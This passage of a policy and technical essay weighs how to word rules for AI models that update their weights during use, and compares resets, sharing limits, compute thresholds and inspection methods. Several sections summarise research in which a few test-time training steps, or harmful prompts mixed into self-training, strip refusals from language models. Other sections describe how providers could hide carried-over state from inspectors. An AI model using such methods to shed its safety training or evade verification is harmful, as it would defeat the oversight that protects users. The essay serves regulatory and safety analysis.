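Each session can still end with a reset, but the reset returns the system to the saved memory. In a TTT layer, loading saved values at the start has the same effect as writing them into the checkpoint as new starting weights. A rule that requires a reset therefore has to specify which values the system returns to. Otherwise, a company could change its model as much as it liked and still comply by resetting it after each session.

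Such a file is difficult to classify even for existing designs. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes MemoryLLM, which keeps its main network fixed and updates a separate pool of internal memory as it runs. The survey classifies the pool as parameters, although a company could store it separately and swap it like a document. A stored KV cache raises a milder form of the problem, because an inspector who has the original text can read that text and recompute the cache from it. To recompute a fast-weight memory, the inspector would need all 10,000 contracts in the right order, along with the update settings.

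Restoring an old state can also undo a deletion. If the firm removes a contract from the memory on Wednesday at a client's request, then reloads Tuesday's backup after a crash on Friday, the memory will contain the contract again.

Tent normalises each activation using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. Suppose three people send pictures to the same service, and one activation has the value 2 for Ana's picture, 1 for the second person's and 3 for the third's. The mean is 2, so Ana's normalised value is 0. If the third person instead sends a picture with the value 6, the mean becomes 3 and Ana's normalised value drops to about −0.46. The model might then classify her picture differently, even though it hasn't changed.

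If the service resets after every batch, nothing persists in the model, and the stranger's picture leaves a lasting trace only in the answer Ana received. A test that compares the model before and after the batch can't detect this influence, because it passed from one person to another within the batch. How long a change lasts therefore doesn't determine whether it affects someone else. Some variants of the method avoid the problem by working with a single image. A language model with fast weights avoids it if each conversation in the batch has its own memory.

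An agent might retrain an adapter to solve a hard programming problem, write down what worked and then delete the adapter. If the original model later reads the notes, it may solve a similar problem immediately. The weight changes are gone, but the notes preserve part of what the agent learned.

Many agents already store what they learn outside their weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes Voyager, which writes reusable code as it explores an environment and keeps it in a library. Another system, SKILL0, first collects skills outside the model and later trains some of them into the model's parameters. In *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, Zhang and Deng (2026) propose that robots similarly turn skills that have worked well as code into weights, so that the skills run faster. A lesson lost from the weights when an adapter is deleted can therefore be trained back into them months later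 from a text file.

Extending the rule to all stored text would cover every chatbot that remembers its user's name. Leaving text out would permit the agent's notes, which an inspector can at least read, though they contain only what the model put into words. Afdideh and colleagues recommend documenting changes to the model separately from changes to the surrounding system, and this example supports doing so.

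### Memories that update at every rate

In these examples a change still has a fairly definite beginning and end. The strongest case against drawing any line based on how long a change lasts comes from *Nested Learning* and its model, Hope. Behrouz and colleagues compare a standard transformer, which has only the fastest and slowest rates of update, to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new lasting memories. A rule about self-modification would rely on the gap between context and trained weights, but they see that gap as a defect to repair.

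Hope fills the gap with a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. If MLP number j has the interval C_j, its weights follow the rule

W_j changes by the sum of its steps over the last C_j tokens, whenever the token count is a multiple of C_j

and stay fixed in between. Suppose the law firm's model has four of these MLPs, with intervals of 16, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million tokens. While it reads a contract of 100,000 tokens, the first updates 6,250 times and the second 100 times. The third updates once, at the very end, so the contract that caused the change barely benefits from it and the next contract gets the full effect. The fourth updates only after 100 contracts, and its change has no single input that it could outlive.

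Hope also combines these MLPs with a version of Titans that modifies more of itself. Slow weights determine the keys, the values and the size of each step in the original Titans, but in Hope they are produced by memories that change during reading, so the way the model learns can change too. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" therefore fits Hope better than most fast-weight designs, although the changes are not guaranteed to be improvements. Hope is a research model, and Behrouz and colleagues tested only small versions.

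Brains seem to lack a sharp boundary too. Zhang and Deng describe people adjusting to a heavier door within minutes but needing weeks of practice before a piano skill becomes automatic.

How long a memory keeps what it learned depends on when the firm resets it, not just on how often it updates. If the firm resets all four MLPs every evening, even the slowest loses its changes within a day. Without resets, traces of Monday's contract may survive for months in the fastest one. Hope's parts can't be sorted into those that change and those that don't, but the firm still has to choose a reset policy, and an outsider can ask what it is.

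### A cutoff on a continuum

A cutoff can be useful even on a continuum. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though a car doesn't become dangerous at exactly 51. Similarly, the European Commission sets a threshold for modifications at a third of a model's original training compute, without claiming that the model becomes a different thing at that point. Such limits work if people can measure the quantity, the clear cases fall on the right side, and mistakes near the line do little harm.

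Duration does reasonably well by this standard. Most methods that retrain a model for a particular input discard the result after that document, prompt or puzzle, while the others keep it for as long as the system runs. Few designs need changes to last between, say, a day and a week, so a 24-hour limit would permit case D and forbid case E without much argument about the cases in between. Hope could eventually keep changes for a few days, but the firm could still reset it daily.

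The time limit would have to run from when the information first enters the changed numbers. If it ran from the start of the session, the firm could save the memory after 23 hours, reload it and begin again. With the limit counted from the first input, the agent at the bank passes it on the second day, and so does the memory built from 10,000 contracts.

Gradual forgetting can't replace a reset under such a limit. If a memory shrinks its old contents by 1% at every token, an entry falls to about 0.004% of its original strength after 1,000 tokens but never reaches zero. Someone would have to decide how faint a trace must be before it no longer counts, which isn't necessary after a complete reset to approved values.

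A time limit wouldn't help Ana, because a stranger's picture affected her answer within a fraction of a second. To protect her, the rule would also have to prevent one person's input from affecting another's results. A time limit also wouldn't cover the agent's notes, which would need a rule about stored data.

How long a change lasts also doesn't show how large it is. A model could read a document that an attacker wrote, lose much of its safety training within ten minutes, do serious damage and then reset on schedule.

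## How far behaviour shifts during one input

There seems to be no public report of a fast-weight model losing its safety training partway through a real task, but researchers have produced similar effects in the laboratory. Text in the context can also change what a model does, so a fair test of how much the weight changes contribute is to give a model the same text twice, once only to read and once to train on as well. If behaviour shifted equally in both cases, a rule that treated them differently would need some other reason, such as how long the change lasts.

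### Refusals after a few training steps

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, made this comparison for refusals. They tested seven open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 50 harmful requests. For each request they trained the model for up to ten gradient steps, collected ten answers and then restored the original weights. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. Training on so little text sometimes made a model repeat itself or write gibberish. The automated judge tended to misclassify these broken answers as compliance, so the researchers counted them as safe.

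In one experiment, models trained on five short examples of a model starting to comply with other harmful requests. As a control, frozen models received the same five examples as earlier turns in the conversation. In another experiment, models trained only on the harmful request itself. All training used LoRA adapters and ran for five steps. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

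| Model | Frozen, request only | Frozen, five examples in context | Trained on the five examples | Trained on the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 34% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 42% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 98% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 78% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 0% | 94% | 4% |
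| Average | 4% | 11% | 95% | 7% |

Five of the seven models refused every request after reading the examples, but all seven complied with most requests after training on them. The software reset the weights each time, so a temporary change was enough to make the models comply. In a separate test on four models, training on examples of one type of harm usually undid refusals for other types too.

Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the updates make models more compliant in general, but their results on harmless requests are mixed. After five steps on the examples, Qwen3 8B refused 0.7% of harmless requests, down from 12.8%, while Llama 3 8B refused 57.8%, up from 30.0%.

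Training on the request alone is closer to what TTT-E2E does, since that model trains on whatever it reads. Antonelli and colleagues report that this raised the average success rate from 4% to 17%, but the 17% uses the best number of steps for each model. With five steps for every model, the average is 7%, and the rates for the two largest models don't change. The requests were only about a sentence long, whereas TTT-E2E takes one step per 1,000 tokens. How far behaviour shifts seems to depend far more on what the model trains on, and who chooses it, than on the fact that it trains at all.

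Putting five short examples in the prompt is a weaker control than it looks, because it is not the best attack on a frozen model. Llama 3 8B refused every request with the examples in its prompt, but a prompt optimised by software succeeded on 68% of requests without any weight changes. Training was still more effective, and combining it with the optimised prompt brought the success rate close to 100%. A regulator who banned temporary updates only because they can break refusals would still have to explain why a prompt that breaks them about two-thirds of the time is acceptable.

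One possible reason to treat them differently is that the attacker needs some influence over training, which a provider can refuse to give. The study's closest example of a deployed system is Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune models. There, training on the examples succeeded on 86% of requests to gpt-oss-120b after five steps and on all of them after ten, for less than $2. Customers use Tinker to change weights, so this shows little about a chatbot whose provider controls the updates. The weakness also appears outside test-time training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals even when the data were harmless.

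A provider can also examine the changed model before the model answers. Antonelli and colleagues built a detector that checks whether an update has made the harmful answers on a private list more probable. On four of the smaller models, it caught every attack and flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. The detector works without access to the training text. An attacker who guessed the answers on the list could probably evade it.

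### When harmful prompts enter TTRL

No weight updates carried over from one request to the next in those experiments, but they do accumulate under TTRL, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed attack prompts into a set of mathematics problems and used TTRL to train five small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on the mixture for at least 250 steps.

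Most of the models became safer. With one collection of attacks, the compliance rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar prompts fell from 36% to 2%. With another collection, it rose from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever a model already tends to do.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the prompts in that last collection before training and with none afterwards. Another part of their account fits this case better: the software counts votes by comparing only the last words of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful answers all end differently, so refusals could win the vote even when most answers comply.

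The added safety came with a loss of accuracy. TTRL without the attack prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 6.5% to 14.0%, but mixing in one collection of those prompts reduced accuracy to zero. In the logs, models began their answers to quite different problems with the same stock sentence.

When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of attacks, the three models whose results they plot also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because the training rewarded following instructions in general. Training on mathematics alone mostly left compliance unchanged. The researchers also found that an attacker could strengthen the harmful effect by combining a harmful request with a mathematics question, and that simple filters did not solve the problem. The study has no control in which a frozen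 model reads the same prompts as context, so we can't tell from it whether the weight updates had more effect than the text alone would have had.

### A model that learns from its own writing

Behaviour can drift without an attacker. TTT-E2E also trains on its own output, so each update changes the model that writes the next piece of training text. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) ran such models for 128,000 tokens in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. Each run started with about 8,000 tokens from a book, and the model generated almost everything else in 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens.

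In the control runs, the model read its own text in the same way, but the software discarded each update from generated text. From time to time the researchers paused both kinds of run and measured the loss L on a human-written passage, then restored the state so that the test itself left no trace. The harm from keeping the updates is

H = (L_last − L_first) with updates kept − (L_last − L_first) with updates discarded

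H was 3.01 nats for a model with about 125 million parameters, 6.00 for one with 760 million and 0.40 for one with 3 billion. Each extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. The smallest model finished with a perplexity of about 600 on human-written text, compared with about 30 in the control. The 3-billion-parameter model did much better, but it was also trained differently, so the result doesn't show that size protects a model.

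The two kinds of run still differed little after 8,000 generated tokens, the length at which Tandon and colleagues had judged TTT-E2E's writing to be reasonable. An evaluation that stopped there would have missed the severe damage that appeared later.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write the text while a separate copy learned from it. This removed over 98% of the damage in the two smaller models. The damage therefore came from the loop, in which the changed weights also determined the next training text, rather than from generated text as such. By the end, the smallest model's writing consisted almost entirely of repeated phrases.

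They then replayed this degraded text to copies of the model that had not written it. At the smallest size, reading the text without updates raised the loss on human-written passages by 1.61 nats, and reading it with updates raised the loss by 3.87, so the weight changes added 2.27 nats. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they added 0.19 nats. This is the most direct comparison of context and weights for ordinary text, and the weight changes clearly have an effect that reading alone does not. Attention in the smallest model reaches back 8,192 tokens, so a bad passage eventually moves out of range, but its effect on the weights can remain.

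The distance the weights moved was a poor guide to the harm. In a matched test with the smallest model, the changing weights ended 0.9% from their starting values in the damaging loop, 1.4% when the frozen copy wrote the text, and 1.8% when the model learned from a real book. The model was damaged most in the loop, where its weights moved least, while learning from the book improved its predictions.

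The harm was also uneven. Late in the runs, the median harm from training on a recorded passage was 0.006 nats, but the mean was 0.75 because 4 of the 24 recorded texts caused all the large failures. A tester who picked three of the 24 at random would more likely than not have missed all four.

Resetting the changing weights every eight chunks removed 94% of the damage but also lost more than half of what the model gained by learning from real text. Resetting every 32 chunks removed 36% of the damage. Mixing in real text helped if it came often enough. When 33 of the 105 chunks were real, about 6% of the damage remained if they were evenly spaced and about 60% if they came in bunches.

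A more selective method kept an update only if it did not worsen the model's prediction of a separate human-written passage. With the smallest model, this method kept 22 of 936 updates from the model's own text, but 89 of 113 in a run on real text, and the model ended close to the control.

Luo and colleagues saw the same failure when they applied an ordinary training method to Qwen3-4B, which has no test-time-training layers. Keeping the updates added 1.23 nats at one learning rate but had no clear effect at a tenth of that rate.

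They also tested agents that trained on their own actions over many tasks. In a simulated online shop, an agent based on Qwen3-4B fully completed 10.5% of tasks, compared with 16.0% without updates, even though its average score, which includes partial credit, rose. In simulated household tasks, an agent based on the newer Qwen3.8-27B ended up completing none of 134 new tasks in two of three runs. Other researchers are developing such agents. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes one whose adapter can train on its own reasoning and actions and keeps the changes until the episode ends.

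These are all research systems, and none of the measurements involve refusals. A model that can no longer predict English might stop being useful before it became dangerous.

### Equal numbers of updates, unequal results

*Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows why limiting the number of updates a model makes would be a poor way for a regulator to control drift. The model tested had 24 layers, about 760 million parameters and a memory of the Titans "memory as a context" type. Its layers were divided into four groups of six. One group updated at every opportunity, one at every second, one at every fourth and one at every eighth. All 24 ways of assigning these rates to the groups give the same total number of updates.

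On 6,000 tests of finding one item hidden in a text, accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% depending on how often each group of layers was updated, with the same checkpoint and texts throughout. The best schedule updated the earliest layers most often and the second group least often. Zhao and colleagues treat this pattern as specific to this checkpoint and task, and results from one model give no reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere. Still, a developer could change a model's accuracy by 14 percentage points without altering the released file or the number of updates.

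A test with short questions might not reveal a difference between update schedules. This model's memory can update once every 16 tokens, so the 24 schedules all produce different update histories only if the input has at least 64 tokens. In SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, only one of the 1,954 questions was that long. Swapping the groups that updated at every fourth and every eighth opportunity left the model's accuracy on the set exactly the same.

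Zhao and colleagues propose a "Control Map" to record what a model had done before each answer. It lists the updates in order and measures their effects separately. They also prove that the number of updates of each kind determines the final state, for every possible sequence, only if any two kinds of update give the same result in either order.

Simple linear attention only adds updates to its state, so the order of a given set of updates does not affect the result. Order can matter under the delta rule, because a later value can overwrite an earlier one. Ten documents can be read in 3,628,800 orders, so if each caused an update whose effect depended on the order, a tester could try only a tiny fraction of them.

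Resetting the weights before each input makes testing more manageable, because the tester then has to account only for what the model has processed since the current input began. The tester still has to use inputs as long and varied as those the model will receive in use. If weight changes carry over between users, the tester would also need to know what earlier users typed and in what order.

Updates can also change unrelated behaviour. In six experiments that used LoRA to teach models new facts, Zhao and colleagues found that the models learned the facts every time, but their success rate on questions that should have been unaffected fell by 31 to 53 percentage points. This much damage is not inevitable, since an established editing method, MEMIT, kept the loss to about 2 points in a separate test. But MEMIT did far worse on another set of questions.

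### Long prompts without weight changes

A frozen model's behaviour also depends on the text in its context. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with up to 200,000 tokens of extra text and no weight updates. At 100,000 tokens, models designed for contexts of 1 million tokens or more had lost over half their performance on both harmless and harmful tasks. Refusal rates changed unpredictably, rising in some models and falling in others at the same length. A safety test with short prompts can therefore be misleading about behaviour in long contexts, even if the weights stay the same. A paper by Afonin and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), reports that narrow examples in the context can also make a model misbehave more generally.

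These findings weaken the case for singling out weight changes, but they don't show that the two effects are the same size. The control in Antonelli and colleagues' study used five short examples rather than 100,000 tokens, and Luo and colleagues measured prediction, not safety. No published experiment seems to have compared how often a model refuses harmful requests after reading a long document with its weight updates on and with them off. That includes experiments on Titans and on the delta-rule layers in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, which people already use.

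Much of the material for such a test already exists. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scatters the parts of a harmful request through as much as 64,000 tokens of text and checks whether a model will put them together. Running those texts through TTT-E2E twice, once keeping the weight updates and once discarding them, would separate the effect of the weight changes from the effect of the text itself. Kimi K3 would be harder to test this way, because switching off its matrix updates would also remove most of its memory of the text.

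## Ways to word a rule, tested on the same cases

Anyone drafting a rule today would have to word it without knowing how temporary updates affect refusals in ordinary use, but they could still test the wording on the six versions of the law firm's model. The rule should allow case A, the ordinary transformer, and forbid case E, which retrains its own weights on each contract and keeps the result. It should probably also allow case B, since people already use Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5.

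### The sample rule

The sample rule forbids any change to an AI system's weights after release, except through an approved update. This gives the expected verdicts on A and E. It also forbids D, even though the firm's software restores the trained weights after each contract. The verdicts on B and C depend on how a court interprets "weights". The court is more likely to rule against C than B, because Google's researchers have described the memory in Titans as parameters.

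The rule has an odder fault in case F, where a memory is saved to disk and loaded the next morning. This doesn't change any of the memory's numbers, so the rule treats F exactly as it treats B or C. People worry about F because Monday's contract still affects Tuesday's work, but that doesn't change the rule's verdict.

The exception for approved updates is also ambiguous. If a regulator has to approve the new values, D can't run at all, because nobody knows the values until the model has read the contract. If a regulator can approve the method of updating, as the FDA does with its change plans, D is easy to permit. But E uses the same method, so the approval would have to cover the reset as well as the update formula.

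### Five other wordings

The table assumes that the memory in C starts afresh with each contract and that no regulator has approved any of the changes.

| Wording | A: KV cache | B: linear attention | C: Titans-type memory | D: own weights, reset | E: own weights, kept | F: saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rule | Allowed | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Same as B or C |
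| No change to the stored checkpoint | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the changes stay out of the file | Allowed |
| No change that survives a reset | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden only if resets are compulsory | Forbidden if a reset must restore approved values |
| No change shared across users or sessions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if each contract gets its own copy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
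| Same full input, same output | Allowed, apart from randomness | Allowed, apart from randomness | Allowed, apart from randomness | Allowed, apart from randomness | Forbidden, unless the input includes all past contracts | Forbidden, unless the saved memory counts as input |
| Limits on capability or conduct | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |

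Each wording also has characteristic errors:

| Wording | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rule | Brief changes that disappear after one document; perhaps models already in wide use | Reloaded memories, if fast weights don't count; agents that learn by writing notes |
| No change to the stored checkpoint | Harmless repairs to the file | Systems that keep learning in memory or in a second file |
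| No change that survives a reset | A keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary | Anything that happens before the reset; systems that never reset, unless the rule requires it |
| No change shared across users or sessions | A correction to instructions that all customers share, if "change" covers text | Drift within one very long session |
| Same full input, same output | Frozen models on busy servers | Large changes within one input |
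| Limits on capability or conduct | Safe systems that fail a badly designed test | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |

A rule that protects only the stored checkpoint is the easiest to enforce but also the easiest to get around. In case E, the firm could keep the retrained weights in the server's memory, or save them under another name, and never change the released file. Also forbidding anyone to run weights that differ from the file would close this gap, but it would forbid case D again.

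The reset wording also has a gap. A system that never resets has no changes that survive a reset, so E complies on a literal reading. The wording separates D from E well if the drafter also makes resets compulsory and specifies when they happen and which values they restore.

One argument for focusing on sharing comes from *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post about AI agents. It identifies three ways a model's goals might change after release. In one, goals and values spread between copies of a model through shared memory banks or online learning, and a ban on sharing would block this. The other two are the developer losing control over how the model generalises, and an agent reasoning about its own objectives. Both could happen within one private session, without any sharing.

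The word "sessions" also bars a company from giving each user a private adapter that never resets. But it may bar a chatbot from remembering a customer's name too, unless the drafter limits "change" to numbers inside the model.

### When a changing model counts as locked

The same-input wording uses the FDA's idea of a "locked" algorithm. A model whose weights change constantly can still satisfy this wording.

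Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 1. For each number it reads, the model outputs the number times w and then raises w by a tenth of the number. Given the input (2, 3), it outputs 2, raises w to 1.2, outputs 3.6 and raises w to 1.5. If the software resets w to 1 after each pass, the same input always produces 2 and 3.6. Without the reset, the second pass produces 3 and 5.1.

More generally, let x be the whole input, W_0 the starting weights and Δ(x) the changes that reading x causes. With a reset, the output is

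y = f(x; W_0 + Δ(x))

W_0 never changes and Δ depends only on x, so y depends only on x. The changing weights are an intermediate step in computing a fixed function. Without a reset, Δ also depends on every earlier input, so the same x can give different results.

A footnote in the FDA's discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, adds that a locked algorithm "does not change with use", so someone could argue that D is not locked because its weights change while the firm uses it. The main text, however, omits that phrase and describes a locked algorithm as one that applies a fixed function. It also divides adaptation into learning and updating, and the update occurs when the new version goes into use. On balance, the paper's definition seems to be about differences between one use and the next, which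 would make D locked.

The verdict also depends on what counts as the full input. A and D both pass if the input is the whole contract, but not if it is a single clause. If it is everything the system has read since its release, E passes too, because anyone who fed the original checkpoint the same contracts in the same order would get the same answers, randomness aside. Nearly any computer program counts as locked if enough of its history is included in the input.

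A workable rule would therefore have to name the unit, such as one conversation or one document, and require the system to start each unit from approved values. It would also have to list what else counts as input, since standing instructions, retrieved documents and today's date affect a chatbot's answers without changing the model.

### Randomness

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question gets different answers. An inspector can easily reproduce the random numbers, because they come from a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers.

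Rounding is more troublesome because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that on a server, this order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together, and therefore on how busy it is.

The lab asked a frozen Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses, and that in reasoning models a small early difference can lead to a completely different chain of thought.

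Read strictly, the same-input wording would therefore forbid case A on a busy server. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of calculations the same regardless of the number of requests. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The mode also works when the model samples its tokens at random.

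Alternatively, the rule could allow small differences, but the drafter would have to say how small. Fast weights could make that limit harder to set, because a rounding error in an inner-loop update goes into the weights and affects every later token. Two runs over the same long contract might then produce different results without any tampering, so a tolerance that suits an ordinary transformer may be too strict for D.

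### Should discarded updates add up?

A rule could also exempt small changes by measuring the computing behind them, as the EU does when it asks whether a company has modified someone else's general-purpose model. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 operations per parameter per token. If a system updates 10^9 parameters while it reads 10^5 tokens, the cost is

6 × 10^9 × 10^5 = 6 × 10^14 operations

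Suppose the original model took 10^25 operations to train. It might have 100 billion parameters, of which the system updates 1%, and about 17 trillion tokens of training text. One third of the original training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than five billion times what a single document requires.

If the service reads 10^10 documents, the total is 6 × 10^24 operations, or 1.8 times the threshold. At 10 million documents a day, the service would cross the threshold after about 18 months and reach 10^10 documents in under three years.

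Whether this total is meaningful depends on whether the weights are reset between updates. In case D, each update starts from the same trained weights and doesn't benefit the next document. The service has made ten billion slightly different models, each produced from the original with 6 × 10^14 operations, so the total would mostly measure how popular the service is. In case E, the updates accumulate in one set of weights, so there is a good reason to add up their operations.

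The counting rules in the EU's guidelines suggest a similar answer, though the guidelines don't mention inner loops. The European Commission (2025) tells providers, as a general rule, to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because the developer chose the 10 by comparing all 100. Computing for failed experiments to generate such text does not count if the developer discards the results. By this logic, D's discarded updates would stay out of the total. But if the company later trained a new model on D's answers, at least part of the computing used to produce them would count.

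The guidelines also define training compute in two ways, which fit inner loops differently. For models with systemic risk, the definition draws on a recital about activities "prior to deployment", whereas an inner loop runs after deployment. For other models, the definition covers computing that directly contributes to parameter updates and doesn't mention deployment, so it might include an inner loop if a court treats fast weights as parameters. It is also unclear who would be modifying the model. The Commission says this needs a case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be important. If each law firm counted only the compute used on its own documents, none would come near the threshold.

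How runs are counted matters more under a lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradients or other learning methods. This excludes prompting but seems to include D. The draft agreement requires monitoring above 10^22 operations and bans training of existing models above 10^23. If a whole service counts as one run, the example would need monitoring after about 17 million documents, in less than two days, and would be banned in the third week. If each document counts as a separate run, the example would never need monitoring.

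The main weakness of a compute threshold is that a change that uses little compute can have a large effect, and no way of adding up the operations fixes this. Afdideh and colleagues cite an argument by Hacker and Holweg that the one-third test may miss activation steering and knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in a model. Removing a model's refusals with a few gradient steps is another example. The Commission calls its threshold only an "indicative criterion". The underlying question in its guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

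### What an inspector could check

All of these wordings need evidence that an outsider can obtain. The simplest is a matching hash, which shows that the slow weights on the running server are still the approved ones. In case D, the inspector would have to leave the weights that the inner loop updates out of the hash, or compute the hash between contracts.

Companies often store weights at lower precision or split them across several chips, so the regulator would need an approved hash for each format. A match also doesn't cover adapters, saved memories or the contents of the fast weights, and it doesn't prove that the matching model answered a particular customer. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the public documentation of 13 providers and found none that let an outsider trace a published safety evaluation to the system in use.

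Reset logs cover what the hash of the slow weights leaves out. After each reset, the software could record the time, the session and a hash of the restored values. If the hashes all match the approved one and the log is accurate, every session started from the approved values. The Oxford AIGI essay also proposes logs of what a model learned after release, but full records would be large. A model with as many fast weights as Kimi K3 that updated them 195 times during a contract would produce about 43 gigabytes of intermediate states. Storing only a 32-byte hash of each state would reduce the total to about 6 kilobytes. The weakness of these logs is that the company writes them, and a system could record a reset that never took place.

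Stored states are the main evidence in case F. An inspector who finds one can see which sessions loaded it, run the model with it and compare the results with those of the approved starting state. This shows that information persists and shows how it affects the answers tested. It doesn't show what the stored state contains, since nobody can read a fast-weight matrix like a file of notes. The inspector also can't examine a stored state that the company has hidden.

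Replay is the most informative check. The inspector takes a recorded contract, starts a trusted copy of the model from the approved values, feeds it the same text and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If the firm's system secretly carried something over from an earlier client, the two sets of answers should differ.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, show how to do this in spite of rounding. For every possible next token i, a model produces a score ℓ_i. The software adds random noise g_i, multiplied by a setting T, and picks the token with the highest total:

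z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

The inspector knows the seed and therefore the noise. Suppose "shall" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, "may" has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9, and T is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model writes "may". On the inspector's machine, rounding might change the totals to 2.11 and 2.39, which still gives "may". If the company's record contained "shall" instead, that word's total would be 0.28 below the total for "may". The inspector averages these shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

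In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed a model to 4 bits per weight. Smaller deviations were harder to detect when the provider and inspector used different processors. The inspector can work faster than the provider did because the whole text is available at once, but some of this advantage would be lost with a model that updates after every chunk.

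These results come from ordinary models such as Llama 3.1 8B. No one seems to have published a test of whether the method can detect the trace that one contract leaves in a set of fast weights, and rounding might erase a faint trace.

An inspector can replay a random sample of sessions. If a system skips its reset in 1% of sessions and replaying a session reliably reveals a skipped reset, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But the firm has to keep its clients' contracts for replay, and clients may object. In case E, it would have to keep every contract since the system's release, or a trustworthy copy of the weights from just before each answer.

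In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace this trust, because they let a company prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for each token from a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

### Explaining changes to users

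A system may pass inspection even though its users no longer understand it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which the same input gives a different output after an update and expert users cannot tell why. For example, a law firm's model might mark a clause as risky on Monday and pass the same clause on Thursday. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an unannounced change can make that experience misleading.

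Announcing every update would not help. If the model updates 195 times per contract and the firm reads 50 contracts a day, the firm would get 9,750 notices a day. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject halting all updates, because a fixed system gradually stops fitting a changing world. They propose thresholds instead. Changes that push a system outside its approved limits must be escalated, while smaller ones stay in the background unless they are large enough to affect how far a user should rely on the system.

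They argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't do this on its own, because a change can be too small to require a new assessment and still alter how people should use the outputs. The effect is hard to measure. For case E, someone would have to rerun a set of standard contracts regularly and compare the answers.

Ferrario and Hatherley focus on differences between earlier and later versions, and set aside cases in which two copies of one system behave differently at the same time. Such differences are normal in a fast-weight model because each open session has its own fast weights. Two lawyers who ask the same question halfway through different contracts may get different answers, though this can also happen with an ordinary transformer.

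### Governing systems as well as models

A ban on changes to a model does not cover an agent with frozen weights that writes itself better tools. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this gap is growing. Much current oversight assumes that what a model can do depends mainly on the computing and data that went into its training. They describe three other sources of ability:

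- more computing while the model answers
- better software around the model, such as tools and teams of agents
- access to restricted assets, such as classified data

Goemans and colleagues cite a method that lets a model with 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's larger o3-mini by combining many attempts at an answer. They also cite Big Sleep, a Google system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability using a language model with a code browser and a debugger. Neither result required new weights. They treat continual learning as a further problem for the future.

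They propose keeping the rules for models and adding others. Companies that build unusually capable systems on top of someone else's model would share responsibility for testing them. Other rules could cover companies' internal safety procedures, what agents may do without supervision, and the cloud services that run agents. In case F, the law firm would bear some of the duty, since it decided to save the memory and knows who loads it. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on part of the burden, but the examples hold up whatever the researchers' motives.

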